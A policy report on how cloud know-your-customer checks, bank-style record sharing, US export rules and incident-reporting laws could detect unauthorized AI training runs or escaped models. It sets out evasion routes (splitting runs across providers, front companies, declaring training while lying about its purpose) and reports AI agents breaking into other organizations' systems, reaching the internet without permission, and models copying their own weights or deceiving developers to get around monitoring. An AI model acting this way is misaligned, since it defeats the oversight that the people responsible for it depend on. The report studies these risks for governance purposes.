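The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has proposed that countries register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that developers could evade the original proposal by training a model across many groups below the limit. MIRI has since added a limit on memory. Its simulations suggest that this nearly doubles the cost of such a run and requires five times as many sites. An evader would need tens of thousands of sites,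 and MIRI expects chip tracking, whistleblowers or inspections to expose at least one. The exact numbers are uncertain because the simulations extrapolate from much smaller experiments.

### How long banks take

Banks already have what cloud providers lack, a central body that receives reports from all of them. FinCEN received almost 28 million filings in the 2024 fiscal year, or about 77,000 a day, according to the Congressional Research Service. Investigators can also ask banks across the country whether they have dealt with a particular suspect, and FinCEN (2020) passes these requests to more than 14,000 institutions. Neither process is fast:

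| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| A bank reports suspicious activity after first detecting it | Up to 30 days, or 60 if it has no suspect |
| FinCEN sends out investigators' requests | Once every 2 weeks |
| Banks search their records and reply | Up to 2 weeks |

If every step took as long as the rules allow, the process would take 58 to 88 days, plus the time investigators need to read the report and prepare a request. A 29-day training run would have finished a month or two earlier. A run on 10,000 H100s, which takes about 290 days, would be 20% to 30% complete.

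The delay matters less for banks because the aim is usually to convict someone. Investigators told FinCEN that 95% of their requests had contributed to arrests or indictments. An arrest is still useful months after the crime, but stopping a training run is useful only before the developer has the finished weights.

Investigators also make these requests about a suspect they can already name. If a training run were split between providers, they would first need to discover that several unremarkable customers are part of the same operation.

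US banks can contact one another directly to look for links between accounts. In June 2026 the US Treasury listed examples of what they may share, including internet addresses and accounts with similar identifying details. The same kinds of information would help link cloud accounts. Banks may share this information in real time, but the law firm Willkie (2026) notes that sharing is voluntary. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, a former bank regulator warns that no court has tested the legal protection for banks that share.

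Five Dutch banks went further and set up a joint company to find payment patterns that no single bank could see, as Finextra's *Dutch banks to create AML transaction monitoring utility* reported. Seferis and Fist want cloud providers to do something similar. The banks began winding the company down in 2024 after deciding that it conflicted with a new EU anti-money-laundering law, according to O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024).

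Singapore changed its law before opening a central platform for banks to share customer information. The Asian Banker's *MAS launches COSMIC platform to strengthen financial system defences* (2024) describes a public consultation in October 2021 and a legal change in May 2023 that allowed the sharing. The platform opened with six banks in April 2024, two and a half years after the consultation. The banks have since used it to identify suspicious networks and close accounts, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026), and adding more banks and more kinds of crime will take another two years.

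Once a system existed, cloud providers could compare records much faster than banks do, because there are far fewer providers than banks and their billing software already contains the important figures. Even a daily comparison would be fast enough for a 29-day run. Singapore's experience suggests that getting permission to compare records could take years.

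## Proposals for cloud providers to know their customers

Comparing records between cloud providers only works if each provider knows who its customers are. Several proposals would require this through know-your-customer (KYC) rules like those for banks.

### Checks for the largest customers

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* set out a detailed plan in 2023. Cloud providers would check only the minority of customers whose use of AI chips reached a threshold. The threshold would initially be set at about the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Government and industry would review it regularly and could lower it if better methods let developers train powerful models with less compute.

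Later that year the pair supported a threshold of 10^26 operations in a comment to the US Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023). They estimated that renting chips for a run that size would cost at least $350 million. At the prices assumed earlier in this report, the same run would cost about $100 million to $210 million, so more companies can now afford to reach the threshold.

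A customer whose order would exceed the threshold would go through the check before getting access. For customers who buy compute a little at a time, the provider would keep a running total, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Anyone who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

The provider would collect three kinds of information:

- The company would supply proof of incorporation, its registered address, a tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers.
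- Each beneficial owner (anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it) would supply a name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity-document number.
- The customer would explain in general terms what the compute is for. If the customer sublets the chips, the provider would look into the people who rent them.

The provider would check these details against government registries and keep records of the large orders it accepted or refused. It would report only customers who fit a high-risk profile defined by the government. Warning signs could include being on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, using money from an unclear source, or requesting far more compute than leading developers normally use.

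A new unit in the Commerce Department would write the rules with the industry, make spot checks and fine providers that broke them. It could also order a provider to pause or end a customer's access. Egan and Heim wanted officials to use the scheme to identify companies that were close to training a leading model and talk to those companies about the risks.

### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

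Heim and colleagues included KYC in a broader plan the next year. They gave providers four roles:

- Securers protect buildings, machines and networks from people who want to steal a customer's model. Heim and colleagues thought ordinary measures could stop opportunistic thieves, but not well-funded experts.
- Record keepers store information about who used which chips and when. After an incident, investigators could use it to find the person responsible.
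- Verifiers confirm who the customer is and check whether the work on the chips matches what the customer declared.
- Enforcers refuse or suspend customers who break the rules. They can also take milder steps, such as reducing the number of chips while they investigate.

A provider that only keeps records may never notice a violation, because nobody looks at the records until someone asks for them. Verifying customers' activity as well can let the provider discover violations itself. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work.

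Cloud providers are poorly suited to verifying AI projects they profit from, because they have a reason to overlook violations. Google trains AI models in its own data centers, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly limits on such partnerships.

### What providers already know

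This table shows how far a provider's ordinary records can answer the questions that KYC asks, based on what Heim and colleagues found:

| Question | What the provider has | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Name, billing address, card or bank details | Customers can fake much of it |
| Who uses the account? | Internet addresses, login times, device type and language | Customers can fake much of it |
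| How many chips, and for how long? | Orders and billing records | Very hard or impossible to alter |
| What kind of work is it? | Power draw and traffic between machines | Customers can disguise the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| What is it for? | The customer's own statement, if the provider asks for one | The provider often can't confirm it without seeing code or data |

From the billing records, the provider can estimate how much computing a customer could have done:

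operations = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds rented.

At the speed assumed earlier, 20,000 H100s rented for 60 days could perform about 4.1×10^25 operations. The customer may have used them for one large training run or hundreds of small jobs. Egan and Heim note that even when all the computing goes toward one model, experiments and repeated attempts can bring the total to two to four times what the training run itself uses.

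Payment details don't prove who is using the chips, because a real company with its own bank account may be renting them for somebody else. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) predicted that providers would also depend on customers to report honestly how they test their models for safety and whether intruders have broken into their systems.

A customer's statement about its workload may be useful even if the provider can't confirm it, because telemetry can contradict it. Heim and colleagues propose that providers ask large customers to declare their workloads, check the declarations with automatic classification, and investigate any mismatch. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

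### Where KYC saves time

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks help mostly before access begins, when a provider can refuse a suspicious customer without losing any compute. Once a customer has access, identity checks don't produce alerts, so the warning has to come from telemetry, a bill or an outsider. KYC still speeds up the response, because staff know whom to call and what the customer said the chips were for.

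In the earlier example, an intruder used 1,000 chips for 13 hours, and staff spent 10 of those hours working out what the alarm meant. If a verified contact cut those 10 hours to 2, the loss would fall from 13,000 chip-hours to 5,000. But if the alert had taken 14 days to arrive, saving the same 8 hours would cut the total delay by only about 2%. KYC is therefore worth much more to a provider that already has good detection.

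The warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold are alerts of a kind, but they show only that a customer is using a lot of compute. They may also leave little time for the identity check:

| Chips | 50% warning | 80% warning | Time left before the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 145 | Day 231 | 58 days |
| 100,000 H100s | Day 14 | Day 23 | 6 days |
| 100,000 GB300 chips | Day 4 | Day 6 | 1.4 days |

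A day and a half is hardly enough time to trace the owners of a foreign company, so for very large orders the provider has to start checking customers before they get the chips. Heim and Egan think this is realistic. In 2023, anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed large clusters for a single customer.

### One suspicious order

A company could order 20,000 H100s for 60 days and say it will use them to run a customer-service chatbot. The order would come to 41% of a 10^26 threshold, so the full check wouldn't apply. The provider's sales staff would confirm that the company could pay the bill of $43 million to $86 million.

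On day 50 the company asks to keep the chips for another 100 days, which would bring its total to about 1.1×10^26 operations. The provider starts the full check and finds that the company is eight months old and belongs to a holding company abroad. None of the owners are on a sanctions list, but it is unclear where the money comes from, so the provider reports the order to the Commerce Department and asks the company for an explanation. The company produces a letter from an investor, and on day 58 the provider approves the extension.

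The cloud provider now monitors the company more closely because it is a large customer. On day 60, a workload classifier flags the company's chips as training a model, because they exchange data at regular intervals and send very little traffic to the chatbot's supposed users. One of the provider's employees sees that this doesn't match the company's declaration and calls the director named in the file, who refuses to explain.

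The provider suspends the account on day 61, when the company has used about 42% of the threshold amount, and tells the Commerce Department. It also blocks access to the company's stored files so the company can't move its partly trained weights elsewhere and continue training.

The response took one day, but the provider had not monitored the customer for two months because the first order was below the threshold. Monitoring from the start could have caught the mismatch in the first week, but the provider would have had to monitor many more customers.

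The company's mistake was to declare the wrong kind of work. If it had said it was training a model and lied only about the model's purpose, the telemetry would have matched the declaration. The provider's best chance to stop it would then have been on day 58, when it could have rejected the investor's letter and refused the extension.

### Front companies, stolen accounts and resellers

The most serious objection to know-your-customer (KYC) checks is that the people they are meant to catch can open accounts through someone else, such as a front company with real documents, a real office and a director who answers the phone.

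Egan and Heim hoped that the US register of company owners would make this harder, but the register no longer covers American companies.

Supporters of KYC reply that very few customers would reach the threshold, so providers could investigate each one much more thoroughly than a bank investigates an ordinary depositor. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers copy the checks banks run on risky clients, which can include paying for an intelligence report on the owners. These checks would probably catch a hastily created company, but they would be less likely to catch a government that had bought an established business.

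Avellar and Grunewald (2026) reach a similar conclusion about sellers of AI chips in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They rate thorough identity checks as moderately effective, because a sophisticated buyer can evade them. They give a low rating to checking whether the declared use fits the customer's line of business, because even a moderately well-funded buyer could set up a company that fits. They based these ratings on their own judgment rather than on tests.

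In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The scheme allegedly replaced missing servers with dummies bearing serial-number stickers, and one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A cloud provider that checks only documents would be much easier to fool than an inspector on site.

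An intruder with a stolen account doesn't need a false identity, because the real customer has already passed the know-your-customer (KYC) check. In these cases, KYC helps only after an alert, by giving the provider a verified contact to call.

A copied model would usually stay far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A model that needs 32 H100s would use about 4×10^23 operations in a year of constant work, or 0.4% of the threshold. Egan and Heim designed their scheme for developing models and left open how to oversee running them. They suggest checking that a customer is a legitimate legal entity, which could stop an AI agent from renting computers for itself, but a check that starts at 10^26 operations would come much too late for that.

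Resellers are another obstacle, because a provider checking who rents chips from a reseller would often have to trust the reseller's information. Avellar and Grunewald found the same problem in chip sales, where a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. They concluded that following every chip through this network isn't feasible.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* reported in 2023 that OpenAI and RAND had argued for such rules, while others warned that the rules could amount to surveillance. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, a 2026 paper, cites criticism that know-your-customer requirements for cloud providers conflict with privacy rules.

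Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme would cover a few large companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's protect people far more than companies. This only partly answers the privacy concern, because the provider would also collect the home addresses and identity-document numbers of the people who own the companies. Heim and colleagues accept that providers would need a sound legal basis for using such data.

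Sending the information to another country's government is harder. Europe's top court has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets.

Allison and Triolo suggest that AI developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. Cloud providers would only confirm that a developer had reported. This arrangement would probably be easier for allies to accept, but it could cause delays of days or weeks when the provider and customer are in different countries.

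The basic check poses less risk to trade secrets, because a customer's identity, chip numbers and rental periods don't reveal how its model works. An investigation can reveal much more, especially if the provider asks the customer to prove what it is training.

### Costs and customers who leave

Financial companies in the US and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Heim and Egan expect KYC for AI chips to cost far less because it would apply to only a few customers, all of them rich enough to afford it.

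The cost of customer checks depends on the computing threshold that triggers them. As chip prices fall, more customers reach that threshold, and regulators may have to lower it as training methods improve. They may also want checks on smaller jobs to catch people who split a training run between providers. Each of these changes would extend the checks to customers for whom the paperwork is a bigger burden.

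The rules could burden small providers most. A large provider can spread the cost of a compliance team over thousands of customers, while a small one may have only one customer big enough to check. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could strengthen the largest companies. They suggest common standards and free software for small providers, which would reduce the cost of the technical work but not the cost of investigating who owns a customer.

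*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over other providers or countries. Some developers would therefore have no need to deceive anyone, and a refusal stops a run only if the other providers also refuse.

The United States has some leverage because three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, according to Allison and Triolo in 2024. Heim and Egan add that data laws and the faster response of nearby data centers may discourage customers from moving. Response speed matters for a chatbot with millions of users, but it gives a developer little reason to stay for a training run, which has no users waiting for answers.

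In the longer term, Heim and colleagues want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for fighting money laundering. The US and its allies could also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that don't join. Cooperation may be harder to get than it was on money laundering, because almost every country benefits from stopping organized crime, while some might see an advantage in attracting AI developers with weaker rules.

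### What happened when banks had to check

Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) rules for AI often point to banking, where such rules have a mixed record. Egan and Heim draw on a legal history of the US Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report large cash transactions. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce this requirement, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, reporting rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive.

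The fine was tiny compared with what banks now spend on compliance, so the prospect of enforcement seems to have mattered more than the amount. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators of cloud providers should be willing to impose serious penalties from the start. They also suggest rewards for employees who report violations, as in banking.

A rise in reports doesn't show that banks prevented more crime. It shows only that they sent more information to the government.

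Banks can also see where their customers send money, and a payment to a known criminal or a sanctioned company is suspicious in itself. Cloud providers lack this advantage because the calculations they see on their chips look much the same for a permitted model and a forbidden one.

### Approval before a run or reports afterwards

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that only verified and approved customers should get enough compute to train a leading model. Cloud providers would have to refuse to supply that much to anyone else, and regulators would inspect the providers' identity records and usage logs. If the checks worked, the speed of detection would matter less, because an unapproved customer would not get enough chips to finish training.

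Avellar and Grunewald also propose audits of how much compute providers supply to each customer, which could enforce future limits on foreign customers. Providers would calculate these totals from billing and usage records and report them twice a year. A 29-day training run could finish five months before it appeared in a report, and even a 290-day run could be more than half complete when it first appeared in one. The audits might deter companies that fear a later penalty, but stopping a run in progress would require much more frequent reports.

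Other proposals focus on checking customers' identity. *How to Regulate the Cloud* recommends that the US Congress order the Commerce Department to finish a proposed rule on checking foreign cloud customers, but without its requirement to report the training of large AI models. Critics had argued that the reports would be hard to administer. Dropping the reporting requirement would make the rule easier to adopt, but officials would lose early notice that a foreign customer was training a large model. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the US already attaches know-your-customer conditions to some export approvals for AI chips.

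KYC is less suited to checking whether rival countries are keeping an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it as a step towards a register of what AI chips are doing, but as unlikely to apply to international verification. A government that wanted to hide a training run could tell the provider to approve the customer.

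## Legal duties to identify users and report incidents

Governments have turned parts of the know-your-customer idea into law, mostly for purposes other than detecting unauthorized AI computing. The US rules on who may use rented chips are export controls, meant to keep computing power away from China and other rivals. California and the EU have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but the time limit starts only when a developer knows about the incident.

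### A US rule on foreign customers that never took effect

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule much like the plan Egan and Heim had published a few months earlier. The rule, whose long title begins *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, originally targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers to hide where their attacks come from.

One half of the rule would have required US companies that sell infrastructure as a service to identify their foreign customers. Infrastructure as a service means computing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice. Providers would have had to determine which customers were foreign and verify the identities of those customers and their beneficial owners. For each foreign customer, they would have kept a name, address, email address, phone number, payment source and the IP addresses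 the customer logged in from. Foreign resellers of US services would have had to run the same checks.

Egan and Heim wanted to check only the largest customers, but this proposed rule set no minimum customer size. A foreigner who rented a few machines to run a copied model would have had to pass the check. A provider could have asked for an exemption if it ran a program to detect and deter abuse of its service. This exemption was the only part of the proposal that rewarded better detection.

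The other half would have required a provider to tell Commerce when it knew of a deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have been due within 15 days of the deal, or of the provider learning about it, and within 30 days if the customer had bought through a foreign reseller. It would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates of the training, and how the customer protected the model's weights.

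Fifteen days is about half the length of the 29-day training run in the earlier example, and 30 days is longer than all of it. But the reporting period could start when the customer signed the contract, perhaps weeks before the chips were ready, so Commerce might have heard about an honest customer's run before it began. If a customer lied about the job, the provider would have had nothing to report until something else raised suspicion.

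Commerce put off defining a large model. The 2023 executive order behind this half of the rule had set a provisional test of more than 10^26 operations, run on machines in a single data center with fast links and a combined theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in a common number format, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach that threshold. Read strictly, the test would not have covered the same run on 10,000 chips, or on chips spread over several sites.

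President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the AI half of Commerce's proposed rule. The identity half rests on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation left in place. Commerce could still finish that half, as *How to Regulate the Cloud* recommends, but it has not. The 2023 order had also required American developers to report their largest training runs to the government, so revoking it ended the main federal reporting duty for training inside the United States.

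### Conditions on chips sold to China

The first of two export rules in 2026 loosened controls. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes US export rules, published it in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. Until then the bureau had normally refused licenses to ship NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China. It now considers each application separately if the exporter meets a list of conditions, and three of these concern people who would use the chips remotely:

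- The exporter must get a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and send it to the bureau.
- The exporter must list every intended remote user who is located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company is based there.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass on weights trained on them to a user the application didn't disclose, unless the bureau agrees.

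The conditions are meant to keep the chips away from military and intelligence users, weapons programs and companies already under US sanctions. An ordinary Chinese AI company can still train models on the chips if the bureau grants the license.

All of this happens before the chips ship. The bureau promises to check exporters' statements routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule sets no deadline for reporting an unauthorized user discovered later. Only the condition on weights covers copies of a model, and it binds only people who agreed to it, which excludes anyone who steals the weights.

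### Renting what a company may not buy

US controls on advanced chips for China began in October 2022, but they covered only hardware, so a company that couldn't buy a chip could still rent access to one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion, repeated in 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that selling computing time over a network was not an export.

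According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia*, Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips to build data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

To close the gap, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369–22 on January 12, 2026. The bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item's, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill then went to the Senate.

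The bill would let Commerce regulate remote access to chips in the same way as exports, but it leaves the details to later rules and does not itself require identity checks. One of its cosponsors, Representative Baumgartner, listed training AI systems "that evade human oversight" among the activities it could prevent, which is close to the danger of a runaway model. But the power would apply only when a foreign person was using the chips.

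### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

The bureau issued its second rule of the year, which covers rented chips, without waiting for the bill. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the 2018 export-control law to skip the usual public comment period before issuing the rule. The rule took effect the day it was published, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

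The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows that the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain foreign-based customers. The rule covers customers that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group with more than 20 members, including China. Johnson describes the restriction as applying to data centers inside those countries, but under the rule's text the data center can be anywhere abroad.

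Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's client alert, gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, added up over all the chips the restricted customers can use. For a single chip,

total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number.

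An H100 reaches about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or fewer of a faster chip. Renting that many would cost $27,000 to $55,000 a day at the prices assumed earlier.

This threshold of about 760 H100s is strict compared with the earlier proposals. At the working speed used in earlier sections, that many chips would perform about 10^25 operations in a year and would need more than ten years to perform 10^26. A restricted customer would exceed the threshold long before it had enough chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time. But 32 chips, about 4% of the threshold, could hold a copy of a very large model.

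The threshold also counts chips, not operations, so a data center can apply it from the first day of a rental.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among its own buildings. The rule counts "linked" data centers together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance work and copy data between them as one system. Chips rented from unrelated operators are harder to add up. A developer would need to use at least 14 operators to rent 10,000 H100s without taking any one of them over the threshold.

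### What a data center has to find out

Exporters and data centers must investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether people in Macau or the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. Checking where a company is registered is not enough. A Singapore company with a parent in Shanghai counts as Chinese, even if there are several holding companies between them.

The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data center starts with no restricted customers but later takes on enough to cross the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license, even if they had no part in the original export. The rule also applies to chips built into foreign-made servers.

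However, the license depends on what the parties know. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is very likely, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to look. A front company with convincing papers could still deceive an operator who looked carefully. The rule also doesn't require the operator to classify the work on its chips, so a customer that has passed the ownership check could train a forbidden model without triggering any alert under the rule.

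There are several exceptions and delays:

- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media, need no license. The bureau considers them less of a threat.
- Data centers that already served restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, until February 17, 2027. After that they risk being cut off from future exports.
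- Some shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

To apply the recommender exception, an operator has to know what the chips are doing. An operator who relies on the customer's description could let a training job through, while workload classification might show that the description is wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether the published detectors can distinguish training a recommender system from training a language model.

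A separate part of the rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Chips for US-headquartered companies are exempt from this part if the exporters report the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). They are meant to show where chips are shipped, not how the chips are used, and a 29-day training run could start and finish between two reports.

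### Which unauthorized runs these rules could catch

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) The rule lists dangers including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation by foreign powers, but the list doesn't include a model that has escaped its developer's control.

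| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Users it is concerned with | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Never finished | All foreign customers of US cloud providers | Foreign hackers and foreign training of large models |
| January 2026 export rule | In force | Remote users from eight countries | Keeping chips sold to China from military users |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House | Foreign persons, once Commerce writes rules | Letting Commerce control rented chips |
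| November 2026 export rule | In force | Companies based in or owned from embargoed countries or Macau | Keeping Chinese companies from renting chips abroad |

These measures apply mainly to one of the four kinds of unauthorized run described at the start, in which a paying customer trains a forbidden model, and only if that customer is foreign. An intruder on a stolen account appears in the records as the real customer. A lab's employee or AI agent uses machines that the lab is entitled to have. An American company could secretly train a model on chips rented from an American provider without going through any of these checks.

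Even a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States seems to fall outside the November rule, because the license covers sending chips abroad or transferring them within a foreign country. Wiley's alert concludes that the rule narrows the old opinion on cloud computing but does not fully overturn it. The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap, since its definition depends on where the user is.

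US export law briefly had a control that dealt with copied models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration, restricted the export of unpublished weights for some advanced models. The bureau never enforced the framework, and the November rule removed most of it, including the control on weights.

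Like other identity checks, the November rule may shorten the time to recognition after an alert, but it does not shorten the time to alert.

The government was slow to respond to a practice that operated in the open. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been using such loopholes for years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Treasury and other agencies had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and that Commerce had stood in the way, according to TechSpot. In this case, most of the delay officials described came after they understood the problem.

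### Deadlines for AI developers

California and the EU impose duties on the companies that build the models, whether American, European or Chinese. These duties cover some cases in which a model escapes control.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers who have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

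The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines, in days, for these reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

| Source | Kind of incident | Report due | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovers the risk |
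| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | Discovers the incident |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Learns its model was involved |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days | Learns its model was involved |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | Learns its model was involved |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Learns its model was involved |

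SB 53 defines incidents more narrowly than the table might suggest. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A thief could copy a leading model and run it secretly for a year, and no one would have to report it to California unless it led to death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

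The EU code treats the theft of weights as a serious breach in itself, including when a model copies its own weights out, so it suits the case of an escaped model better. Its five-day reporting deadline is still much longer than the roughly five hours it would take to copy out the 2.4-terabyte model over a fast connection, so the report would usually come after the theft had succeeded.

The AI Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or after the developer knows that it will. A run on 100,000 H100s would pass that mark on the third day. A developer normally knows the planned size beforehand, so the notice could reach the Commission before the run starts, but someone training a model in secret would not send one.

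### The clock starts too late to speed up detection

Every incident deadline in the table begins when the developer already knows about the incident. The time from the start of an incident to the authorities hearing of it is therefore

time to report = time to alert + time to recognition + legal deadline.

The last term mattered little in the incidents of 2026. The table below shows the date each activity began, the date the company understood it, and the longest delay each set of rules would then have allowed. It assumes that all three incidents were reportable, which is doubtful, especially in California.

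| Incident | Start to recognition | With the EU code's 5 days | With SB 53's 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 9 days | 14 days | 24 days |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | 55 days | 60 days | 70 days |
| Anthropic's earliest incidents | 85 to 114 days | 90 to 119 days | 100 to 129 days |

If the EU's reporting deadline were one day instead of five, a regulator would have heard about the forbidden internet access at OpenAI after 56 days instead of 60. A strict deadline can also give a company a reason not to look hard for incidents, because it only has to report the ones it discovers. Fines for poor monitoring would counter that incentive, but these deadlines don't come with any.

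Some other duties could lead to earlier discovery. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents, and to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers who sign the EU code agree to look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers, and to make it easier for users and outsiders to report them. None of these duties sets a time limit for detecting an incident.

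An anonymous channel helps when someone inside a company has seen a danger and fears the consequences of speaking up. It would probably have made little difference at OpenAI, where staff failed to escalate the early signs, or at Anthropic, where nobody had read the records.

Enforcement has come even later. Johnson reported in CyberScoop that California is suing OpenAI over its agents' hacking. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed more than four months earlier that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

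The Commission may first have to establish that the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exempts the labs' security tests. If those lawyers are right, an agent's escape during a test of an unreleased model would not trigger the EU's deadline for reporting incidents.
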